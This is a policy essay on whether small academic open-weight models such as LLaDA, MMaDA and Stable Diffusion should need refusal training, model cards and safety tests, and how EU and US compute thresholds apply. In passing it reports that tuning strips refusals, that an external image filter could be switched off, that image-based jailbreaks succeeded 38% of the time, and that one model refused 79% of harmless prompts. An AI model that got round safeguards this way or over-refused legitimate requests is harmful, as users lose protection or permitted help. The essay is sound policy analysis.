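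Adding 50,000 examples of refusals and of harmless requests that sound harmful to LLaDA's set of 4.5 million instruction pairs would enlarge it by roughly 1% and raise the computing bill for that stage by a similar proportion. Some of the examples could come from public collections such as Tulu 3. The greater demand is on people's time, because someone has to choose the data, check that the model hasn't begun refusing harmless questions, and perhaps repeat the process if it has. Hugging Face also asks developers to consider the social burden of building safeguard datasets, since people have to produce and label the material.

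A two-person group with a deadline might reasonably decide that it can't do safety training well. A team partnered with a large company has less of an excuse.

### Whom refusals stop

Refusals may do little good once a model's weights are public, because tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and tuning, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. Tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Some researchers are working on safeguards that resist tuning, but a small team can't count on those yet.

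Advocates of unrestricted release can best answer demands for safety training by conceding that a model without refusals is a little more dangerous than the same model with them, then asking whose misuse the refusals would prevent. Tse and colleagues sort possible misusers into four groups: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The last three groups can remove refusals themselves, and ordinary users can download a version from which someone else has removed them.

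Safety training constrains ordinary users more than determined misusers, and mostly those ordinary users who aren't trying to get around it. These people matter too, even if this pattern may sound like a reason to skip the training. A teenager might ask a chatbot about starving herself. A company might build a study helper on an unusual new model because it is fast, without noticing that nobody trained it to decline anything. Neither would go looking for a model with its safety training removed.

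Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for intentional misuse, so it doesn't cover harms like these. The marginal risk is also different. The scammer could otherwise use a stronger model without refusals, but the study-helper company would probably have used an ordinary chat model that would often have declined, so choosing the research model makes its customers less safe. The model's weakness at science doesn't help much, because giving a distressed person bad advice doesn't take graduate-level knowledge.

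No one knows how often this happens with research models. Most downloads of LLaDA probably come from researchers or automated systems, and few companies would choose it for a product, so the expected harm from leaving out refusals is likely small. Adding refusals would also take fairly little work, at least for a team like LLaDA's, and the argument that determined people will get around them doesn't establish whether that work outweighs the expected harm.

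### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, is the hardest case for people who trust marginal-risk arguments. It also began as university research, growing out of work by a computer-vision group at LMU Munich and researchers at the software company Runway. The start-up Stability AI supplied the computing. The weights became public in August 2022. Hugging Face lists it as an example of staged release, in which developers open up access gradually.

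The release included a separate filter that checked each finished picture and blocked those it classed as sexual. Because the filter was not part of the image model, anyone running the software could switch it off. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards of this sort as trivial for users to disable once they have the weights.

People had long made fake sexual images in Photoshop, and before 2022 a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to this kind of abuse and concluded that open image models had nonetheless added considerable marginal risk, and that plausible defences seemed hard. People could tune a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the tuned version far more easily than Photoshop. Many of the models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Kapoor and colleagues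 reported that people had used open models to make vast amounts of such imagery over the previous two years, with "clear, demonstrated harm" in several incidents.

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This finding covers open image models as a group, so it doesn't show how much of the abuse involved Stable Diffusion and how much involved its successors. But Stable Diffusion was the most prominent early release, so an account of the abuse should include it.

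Even Hugging Face, which generally plays down the difference between open models and other software, treats non-consensual intimate imagery as a separate case. In 2024 it called such imagery the most serious and pressing risk from new models. It added that the most concerning models fall well below the proposed compute thresholds, and that groups with moderate resources could train them from scratch. A team therefore can't infer from low training compute that its image model is safe.

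An academic image model did much more damage than an academic text model seems likely to do, partly because of timing. In August 2022 people had no comparable image generator that they could download and alter freely, whereas LLaDA arrived when better text models were widely available. The output also matters, because a sexual image of a real person does harm as soon as someone shares it, while instructions for a weapon are useless without materials and skill. No equivalent of the spam filter exists for images that circulate in private or encrypted groups.

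This doesn't refute the framework, which led to the right conclusion about images. But it was published eighteen months after the weights were released, and a method for estimating risk can prevent harm only if somebody applies it before release. A team that only asserts that "research models add little marginal risk" has not carried out any of the framework's six steps.

The aftermath also shows how developers can excuse almost any release by comparing its risks with those of models already public. Kapoor and colleagues note that people will go on misusing public image models, whatever safeguards future models have. Every later team can therefore truthfully say that its model adds little risk, and each harmful release makes that argument easier to make.

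The refusal training used in chat models would not have suited Stable Diffusion, which doesn't write replies. The relevant choices were about which images to train on, and Hugging Face favours limiting data that would make a model easier to misuse. Although the case is a poor argument for giving every research model refusal training, it is a strong argument against presuming that a university release is harmless.

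### Where unified multimodal models belong

The text that a unified multimodal model such as MMaDA generates raises the same issues as LLaDA's, and the answer is equally reassuring. Its images share the features that made Stable Diffusion dangerous: they can do harm without any further steps, an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a home computer, and people can tune the weights. Some unified models may be worse in one respect, because a model that can edit photographs could produce a fake of a real person without any tuning.

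The case for releasing unified models is stronger than it was in 2022 because abusers now have dedicated image generators, many of them tuned for abuse. They have little reason to switch to a research model that produces worse images, so the added risk may be low for now. A team can't support this argument with scores in mathematics or general knowledge, because it depends on image quality and ease of use. The team would have to compare its model's images with those from existing open generators, and check in particular how readily the model alters photographs of people.

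On balance, unified models belong with the image case unless a team shows otherwise. A team that can't run those checks could publish the weights for understanding images and writing text, and withhold the component that generates images. Researchers would lose part of what makes the architecture interesting, and outsiders might attach their own image generator. Even so, most of the scientific value would be public, and the team would not be releasing a ready-made tool for faking pictures.

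## The case for required testing and disclosure

A research team may be right that its model adds little risk, but without tests it is guessing, and others can't check its claim unless it publishes the results. Supporters of required testing and disclosure would therefore make both a condition of release, without requiring changes to the model.

### From smile detectors to chat models

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were responding to faults discovered only after companies had put models to use. Joy Buolamwini, then an MIT graduate student, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that computer-vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned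 women. Because an average accuracy score hides such errors, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions, much as makers of electronic parts do for different operating conditions.

The model card template from Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. Besides test results, it covers the intended users, uses the developers advise against, known risks and an address for questions. The sample card for a smile detector, for instance, lists judging emotions as a use to avoid. If developers can't determine a risk, they should write that they considered it and that it remains unknown. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a careful review would come before the card, and that the developers would already have found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks.

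The model card for a chat model has to break the results down by type of harm, language and medium because the model accepts any request, whereas a smile detector does one job and people can agree on most of the right answers.

Partnership on AI, whose partners come from across the AI field, later issued six recommendations on the wider question of how to publish risky research. They are addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The organisation considers open publication the responsible choice in most cases. For riskier work, it suggests options such as releasing a model in stages or only to people who ask. It notes that few researchers have training in risk assessment and that a heavy review process would put small organisations at a disadvantage. It would therefore like a quick way to clear low-risk work and a shared pool of experts to advise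 on the rest.

By 2024 the idea had spread to general standards for openness. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists evaluation, risks and mitigations among the things a card should cover. But these are recommendations. The framework's only firm rule for cards is that they must have an open licence, so a card with no safety results could meet it.

Casper and colleagues are among the most prominent current supporters of fuller disclosure. The group of 22, which includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, concludes that managing the risks of open weights will depend on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. When they tried to compare attempts to filter dangerous material out of training data, they found that model cards often omitted how much data the developers had filtered or how much computing the filtering took. They also list earlier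 proposals for documenting code, methods and test results, including proposals by the UK institute and by Elizabeth Seger, a co-author at the think tank Demos. But they don't propose excusing a team from safety training in return for disclosure, an exchange that suits small research models better than the powerful ones they mainly discuss.

### A minimum card

A useful minimum disclosure would have seven entries and fit on one page. The table shows what the LLaDA team could have written for its chat model.

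| Entry | For LLaDA 8B Instruct |
|---|---|
| Training stages, done and not done | Pretraining and instruction tuning. No preference training, no reinforcement learning, no deliberate training to refuse. |
| Results on harmful requests, for each medium | Text only: share of harmful requests answered and of harmless ones refused, by category and language, with the exact checkpoint and generation settings. |
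| Comparison with the parent model | None, because the team trained LLaDA from scratch. (MMaDA's team would run the same prompts on LLaDA.) |
| Known failure modes | Answers can change sharply with the generation settings. |
| Intended users | Researchers who study how language models generate text. |
| Contact | A group address that someone will still read after the first author leaves. |
| Warning | Do not put this model in front of the public without adding safeguards and testing them. |

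The entry on training stages needs numbers. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on 350,000 preference pairs and gave approximate shares for seven kinds of task, from creative writing to reasoning. Those shares add up to 98%, and the remaining 2%, or roughly 7,000 pairs, was what they call "a small portion of safety and other tasks". So LLaDA 1.5 received some safety training, but readers can't tell whether it involved 6,000 examples or 60, or what behavior they trained.

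A unified multimodal model needs separate results for text answers to text-only prompts, text answers to prompts that include an image, and generated images, because a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Hugging Face is in the best position to enforce the minimum, because it controls the download page and could make the entries compulsory. A conference such as NeurIPS already asks authors about safeguards, but it often sees the paper after the weights are public. Voluntary testing and disclosure would probably work badly, because a team that publishes a poor refusal rate looks worse than a rival that never measured one. Partnership on AI has similar worries about careful groups losing out to less careful ones.

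### What the tests cost

Suppose a team runs 3,000 prompts, lets the model write 256 tokens in reply to each, and gets 30 tokens a second from one chip:

3,000 × 256 / 30 = 25,600 seconds ≈ 7.1 hours

Pretraining LLaDA took about 130,000 GPU-hours. The test would add 7, or roughly 0.005%, and would cost $14 at $2 an hour. The comparison looks similar for newer models. *LLaDA-o* (2026) describes a multimodal diffusion model whose three training stages took about 87,600 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues' preference training was a much smaller job, but it still took about 405 GPU-hours.

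The team could use 1,000 harmful requests in English, 1,000 in another language, and 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. If the model answered 20% of the English ones, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with 5.5 points for 200 prompts. Testing a parent model as well, with three generation settings for each model, would raise the total to about 43 hours. A small group could still do this much testing. The experiments in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) involved running LLaDA for about 150 hours on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card.

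A second model can then do most of the work of judging which answers are harmful. In *Apertus*, a report on a Swiss university model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a freely available 8-billion-parameter safety classifier as the judge in one toxicity test and cut the test to a tenth of its usual size. This let them run everything on their own machines, though they warn that the results aren't comparable with scores on the full version.

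Automatic judges make mistakes, so people should read a sample of the answers. If two people each read 300 answers at two minutes an answer, they need 20 hours in total. At $40 an hour, that costs $800, almost sixty times the bill for chip time. Image tests are more distressing for reviewers, and some are illegal in many countries, where generating sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose.

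Expert tests for dangerous capabilities cost far more because they take specialists in weapons or hacking, and a university group may not know any. Requiring these tests for LLaDA would be unreasonable, since its chat version scored 31.8% on the GPQA science questions, not far above guessing. For a model that weak, the model card could state that no expert has tested it. A much stronger model would need the tests, and its developers can usually afford them.

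### What Apertus disclosed

Apertus is a family of open models led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its architecture isn't new, and few academic groups could match the project's resources. Training the larger of the first two models took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly sixty times as many as LLaDA. But a small group would need few resources to disclose much of what the team did.

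Near the front of their report on the first version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". They tested it alongside 18 other open models and published the unflattering results too, including that the 8-billion-parameter version complied with 16.2% of direct harmful requests. They explain that they did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) because they considered that a job for whoever deploys it. They also set up a public page where users can report bad outputs.

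*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the second version, goes further by giving results after each stage of training, which lets readers see where a behaviour came from. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the smaller model refused 3.6% after instruction tuning and 79.0% after preference training. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend matters more than the level, but a downstream developer can see which checkpoint to avoid. The same model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in text, whereas attacks that used images succeeded 38.0% of the time. Although the two tests differ in more than the medium, anyone who saw only the text result would badly overrate the model's safety.

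Xu and colleagues also list common AI risks and mark each as evaluated, partly evaluated or not evaluated. They admit they didn't finish one test in time and withheld their manual results on self-harm because they couldn't be sure the tests measured the right thing. Before release, they gave access to outside experts, including a Swiss government laboratory for chemical and biological threats, and a single serious finding could have stopped the release. They also voluntarily published a code-of-practice document, although EU law exempts many open models from some of this paperwork.

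Their safety sections still have weaknesses:

- The summary describes toxicity as low throughout. The results table shows that on a multilingual test it rose from 4.7% in the first version to 7.9% in the second for the smaller model, and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one.
- The risk list marks chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as evaluated. An appendix explains that the team's own scenario, an attacker working at home, leaves out biological and nuclear weapons.
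- In manual tests the models warned users about harmful health advice in English, German, French and Italian, but not consistently in Serbian. This too is in an appendix, and the section on limitations doesn't mention it.

The report runs to more than 130 pages, and a developer planning a health chatbot for Serbian speakers could read the whole limitations section and still miss the most important finding. A one-page card with fixed entries might protect people better, provided the team puts its worst results on it.

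Outsiders could find such gaps because the team had published so much. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), which appeared a month after the second report, points out that the reported safety tests cover neither Romansh nor Swiss German. The team had trained the model on tens of thousands of Romansh examples, so people will presumably use it in Romansh. If the team had reported only "multilingual safety testing", the omission would have been much harder to spot.

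### Objections

Compulsory cards could produce thousands more generic statements like the one in the first LLaDA paper. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card is only as useful as its creators are honest, and doubted that anyone would soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading results. Requiring numbers helps, because a team can't copy a refusal rate from another paper without making a false statement. Since the weights are public, anyone with $14 can also repeat the test, whereas outsiders can't check a closed model so thoroughly. A team could still choose prompts and settings that make its model look better, and perhaps nobody will check an obscure release.

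Researchers who build new architectures also complain that standard test software may not run on their models. Some bias tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which a diffusion model can only estimate. A refusal test is easier to adapt because it needs only a program that takes a prompt and returns text. Any team that has published maths scores for a chat model already has such a program.

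Getting a meaningful score is harder, because LLaDA's answers depend heavily on the generation settings. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA Instruct solved 73.8% of the GSM8K problems under one rule for keeping predicted words and 12.9% under another. The second rule makes the model fill its answers with end-of-text markers and stop too early. Answer length also matters, because the user sets it in advance. *Beyond Fixed* (2025) reports 48.0% on the same problems with 64 tokens and 83.8% with 1,024.

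These failures could give a broken setup an excellent safety score. If LLaDA returns an almost empty answer to a harmful request, an automatic judge will probably count it as harmless. The team can catch this by running ordinary requests under the same settings and reading some of the answers. Familiar architectures have similar problems. Xu and colleagues found that one vision-language model scored 15.8% on a test of diagrams because it answered in sentences when the software accepted only single letters. The same answers scored 64.3% under a more tolerant scorer.

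Publishing a low refusal rate might also advertise the model to people who want to misuse it. Partnership on AI takes this worry seriously and asks how far such people lack ideas and how far they lack resources. It raises the option of authors sending their discussion of risks to reviewers privately. The worry seems weak for a small text model, because anyone who downloads it can find out in a few minutes whether it refuses, and stronger models without refusals are easy to get. A team can also publish totals by category and keep the prompts and answers private. Xu and colleagues similarly withheld the criteria for their manual tests, which they thought could help malicious users, and offered the review report on request. If a team discovers that its model is seriously dangerous, it should reconsider the release, because leaving the result off the card wouldn't make the weights safer.

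Finally, disclosure only helps if someone reads it. A teenager who uses a study helper built on LLaDA will never see LLaDA's model card, and the company that built the study helper may not read it either. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that some people notice them, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the warnings. A gated download makes the warning harder to miss. The Apertus team uses one to record that each user accepts its rules, and to send updates to people who deploy the model. But a company in a hurry can click through a gate. Its customers would then be no safer than if the team that released the model had tested nothing, whereas refusals trained into the weights would have protected some of them even if nobody read the warning.

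## The case for duties that start at a compute or capability threshold

Supporters of thresholds want safety duties to begin only where a model is big enough, or capable enough, to justify them. Testing how LLaDA handles harmful requests would cost about $800, a small fraction of its $260,000 training bill. Each of the tiny Parc models would have cost about $5 to train at the same chip prices. Requiring the Parc team to spend 150 times that on a refusal test would protect nobody, because the models can't usefully follow instructions.

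### Matching the duty to the model

A duty is worth imposing when

r × H > K

where H is the harm a release can be expected to cause, r is the share of that harm the duty would prevent, and K is what the duty costs. The cost of a given test depends little on the model's size. The expected harm usually grows with what the model can do, so below some level of capability the duty costs more than it saves.

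*Beyond the Binary*, a think-tank paper, counted over 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Testing all of them at $800 each would cost over $160 million, and much of that would be spent on near-copies that hardly anyone uses. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others, and the paper argues against applying one set of rules to all models.

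The inequality is no reason to set only one threshold, though. A refusal test is cheap, so it could be required above a low threshold. Tests by weapons specialists are expensive and should be required only above a much higher one.

A compute threshold is attractive because a team can calculate training compute before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities that early. The team then knows which rules will apply while it can still change its plans.

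### The two European lines

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition has no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

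The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and treats this test as indicative. A model above the threshold is out of scope if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is in scope even if it falls below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

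An earlier draft put the line at 10²². In a footnote, the Commission explains that its reference examples below 10²³ had included several models that non-commercial groups, such as academic teams, trained purely for research. It decided that these models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, and raised the line. That is good evidence that the Commission doesn't want to burden academic research. But it didn't exempt academic developers, so the change doesn't protect a team whose next model crosses the new line.

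The second threshold, set in the Act itself, is 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to areas such as public health or security. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. LLaDA used about a ninetieth of the threshold amount.

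| Duty | General-purpose model | The same model under a qualifying open licence | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
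| Adversarial testing and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Below the systemic-risk level, none of these duties requires a team to train a model to refuse anything. The duty closest to a safety disclosure is the technical documentation, which must include the model's evaluation results, and the open-source exemption removes it. The Commission reasons that a model with public weights and documentation is already transparent. That is less true of the model's behaviour than of its architecture, since LLaDA and Dream were both open in this sense and neither was released with a refusal rate.

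### Research, commerce and licences

An academic release might fall outside the AI Act altogether. The Act contains two exclusions for research, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it ends on release. The other covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The LLaDA team could invoke the second because it built the model to answer a scientific question. But the team also chose a licence that lets any company put LLaDA in a product, which makes it harder to argue that research was the "sole" purpose.

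The Act also applies only to providers that place a model on the market, a condition that may help academics more. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of doing this, but wants each case assessed separately. The criteria in its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, include how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and in principle they exclude occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. A university group that posts the weights behind a paper has a decent claim to similar treatment, unlike a company that posts weights to attract customers to its cloud service.

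The commercial test can produce odd results. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, so a firm's in-house model could be in scope while a university's model with hundreds of thousands of downloads is not. The test is even harder to apply to joint projects. The Commission would usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but LLaDA's project leaders were split evenly between a university and a company.

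If the Act does apply, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. A research-only licence doesn't qualify because it restricts use, and the European Commission lists it among its examples of licences that fail. Yet a research-only licence is also the best evidence that a release is purely scientific, which supports the research exclusion. If a regulator rejects that argument, the team loses the open-source exemption as well and has to do all the paperwork, which is more than it would have had to do under an open licence.

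The exemption leaves more room for safety measures than this suggests:

- A licence may prohibit specific dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.
- A team may verify users before they download the weights. It must not use the gate to gather personal data for other purposes, because the Commission treats that like charging a price.
- The team must publish information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. LLaDA's first model card, which consisted of a licence line, would not have met this condition by itself, though the paper might have filled the gap.

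The last condition is the closest EU law comes to requiring a model card from small teams. A team could meet it without measuring refusals, but would find it hard to describe a chat model's limitations honestly without mentioning the lack of safety training.

### Working LLaDA through the test

The annex to the guidelines uses the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, written 6PD, and counts the *total* number of parameters. For LLaDA that means

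6 × 8.02 × 10⁹ × 2.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.11 × 10²³

which is 11% over the line. With the 6.98 billion non-vocabulary parameters that Nie and colleagues count, the result is 4% under.

The annex supports the higher figure, but not conclusively. A footnote to the formula describes 6PD as "non-embedding" compute, the narrower count the LLaDA team used. The Commission also accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and the two figures differ by only 15%.

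Counting the operations more directly helps to settle the matter. LLaDA's vocabulary parameters form two tables of about 0.52 billion each. The model merely looks up entries in the first, at almost no cost, but it multiplies by the second for every token. Including only the second table brings the count to 7.50 billion parameters and the total to 1.04 × 10²³. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with every other token in the passage. LLaDA has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, and trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, so this adds

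12 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁹

operations per token, or 1.5 × 10²² over the whole of pretraining. The sum is about 1.2 × 10²³.

The Commission also allows an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed achieved in training. Its worked example for a language model uses 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation. With those figures, LLaDA's 130,000 chip-hours give 2.3 × 10²³ operations. This is probably too high, because the direct count implies utilisation of roughly 26%.

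| Method | Estimate for LLaDA 8B | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD without vocabulary parameters (the team's count) | 9.6 × 10²² | No |
| 6PD with all parameters (the annex's count) | 1.11 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Direct count of operations | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 2.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

Instruction tuning barely changes the compute total. Three passes through the data would have added only about 2%, even if every training pair had filled a 4,096-token window.

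LLaDA is therefore most likely just above the threshold. Even if it were just below, it might well count as a general-purpose model because it chats, translates, writes code and solves maths problems. Whether the Act applies depends more on whether the release was a commercial activity. A release by Renmin alone would probably have been out of scope, but Ant Group's involvement makes that less certain for LLaDA.

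If LLaDA is in scope, its MIT licence should qualify for the exemption, and the team would then need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. LLaDA came out in February 2025, so neither is due yet.

Newer models get no such delay. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. If it is about the same size as LLaDA, it took around five times as much compute and is clearly over the threshold, however one counts the parameters.

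So a small difference in how training compute is calculated could decide whether the LLaDA team has to describe its training data, but it would not affect whether the team has to test how the model responds to a request for help with a crime.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act this year through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was signed on 8 July, according to the official record, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives 27 July as the date it entered into force and lists eleven amendments. None of them changes either compute threshold, and the duties on general-purpose models still apply.

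Two of the amendments matter for unified multimodal models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have no compute threshold and no open-source exemption. A developer may not supply a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them "without requiring significant technical modification" if the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

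The bans apply to systems, not to bare weights, and the exclusions for research and non-commercial supply still apply. The bans might or might not cover an academic team that publishes an image generator with a script for running it. It is also unclear whether a user who tunes a generator on a few photographs of one person has made a "significant" modification. Still, for the harm that open image models have caused on a large scale, the EU chose to regulate what a system can produce, regardless of how much computing went into it.

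### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have set their thresholds far above the compute used for academic releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 900 times LLaDA's compute and 15 times that of the larger first-generation Apertus model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about each new frontier model.

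New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar limits. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

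The compute limit keeps universities out of these laws. The revenue limit would do this badly, because many large American universities take in well over $500 million a year. Companies like Ant Group and ByteDance, which contribute staff and chips to academic projects, take in far more. An explicit exemption for universities makes little difference while none of them trains models at 10²⁶ operations. It could matter later, and would then require deciding which joint projects are academic.

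A team in any of these states could publish LLaDA without having any duties under the three laws. People who think small text models add almost no risk would consider this the right result. The laws therefore also offer no guidance to a team that wants to know how to release such a model responsibly.

### How well compute tracks capability

A fixed compute line covers less and less dangerous territory, or more and more, depending on how efficiently developers train. Lately they have become more efficient very quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues placed models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁵ operations would take 10²³ after

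ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

and a capability that now takes 10²⁶ would get there in just under four. A model with LLaDA's budget could then do what today's systemic-risk models do while remaining at the bottom of the EU's scale. This is a rough extrapolation. Some improvements may work only in very large models, and companies keep others secret, so academic teams could be slower to benefit.

Compute thresholds already miss some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California would not count those as frontier models based on compute alone. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high,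 which suggests that regulators need developers' own records. Open models have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training compute is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Compute is an especially unreliable measure for new architectures. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which masked diffusion models needed 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to predict text equally well. They respond that this kind of prediction score is only an indirect guide to usefulness, and that their own masked diffusion model, LLaDA, roughly matched autoregressive models trained on the same data across six tasks, at budgets of up to 10²³ operations. How much compute one design needs to match the other is therefore still disputed. A threshold based on Transformers will cover harmless models if a new architecture proves less efficient, and miss capable ones if it proves more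 efficient.

The official count also leaves out much of what a model can inherit. Developers don't have to include the compute behind a larger model whose answers they used to teach a smaller one, or behind publicly available synthetic data. Conversions show how large the inherited share can be. Dream's team spent about 2.6 × 10²² operations on its own training, but started from a Qwen model that had already taken some 8 × 10²³. (The EU has a separate rule for people who modify someone else's model.)

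The worst mismatch concerns images. One of the Commission's reference models is an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which works out at about 10²³ operations. The model card for the first public version of Stable Diffusion listed 150,000 hours on the same kind of chip. By the Commission's method, that comes to

150,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 8.1 × 10²²

so a model at the centre of the best-documented case of harm from an academic release would have fallen just under the *lower* line.

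Compute is still useful evidence. For text models in 2026, a gap of several hundredfold is decent evidence that LLaDA can't do what the best systems can. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But compute is a much better guide to whether a team can afford safety work than to what its model can do. A group that has spent $260,000 on chips can afford an $800 test, and a group that has spent $5 shouldn't have to pay for one.

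### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold addresses the second question directly. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered scheme for advanced models, in which the degree of openness depends on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. Developers could release more capable models under suitable conditions, but would withhold or restrict any model that posed a credible threat of misuse. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would define the risk levels and assess the models, and governments would enforce the results.

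Those assessors are scarce, which is a problem for small teams. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the field of outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. No safety institute will examine every diffusion model that a doctoral student uploads. If releases had to wait for such an examination, a scheme meant to allow selective openness would in practice ban small teams from publishing.

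A workable version would begin with a screen that the team runs itself, and call in outsiders only if the results are high.

| What to measure | Who could do it | Could LLaDA's team? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, science, maths and code | The team | Yes, and it already had |
| Response to harmful requests | The team | Yes, for about $800 |
| Realistic images of identifiable people (unified models only) | The team, with legal advice | Not applicable |
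| Practical help with weapons or hacking | Outside specialists | Probably not |

The screen could compare the new model with the strongest open model that runs on the same hardware. LLaDA's chat version scored less than half as high on the GPQA science questions as the best open model that fitted on one gaming graphics card in mid-2025. A team with results like these could reasonably skip the specialists, but a team whose model came within a few points of the best open model should ask for their help. By then it would probably have a corporate or government partner that can arrange it.

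A team that tests its model with poor generation settings could wrongly place a capable model in the lowest tier. LLaDA's maths scores, for example, collapse under some settings. Researchers have a reason to avoid this mistake because they want high scores in their papers, and a regulator could use the team's best result in any publication. But if high scores began to bring expensive duties, some teams might stop reporting the tests that determine their tier.

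A standard can either stay fixed or move as the most advanced models improve. The EU's systemic-risk category covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A moving standard fits the marginal-risk argument, since an old capability adds little risk once everyone has it. But academic teams would almost never reach it. If a certain level of help with biological weapons is dangerous, it remains dangerous after more advanced models appear, and a small lab may reach that level several years later without triggering any rule. For the few capabilities that could kill large numbers of people, a fixed standard seems safer.

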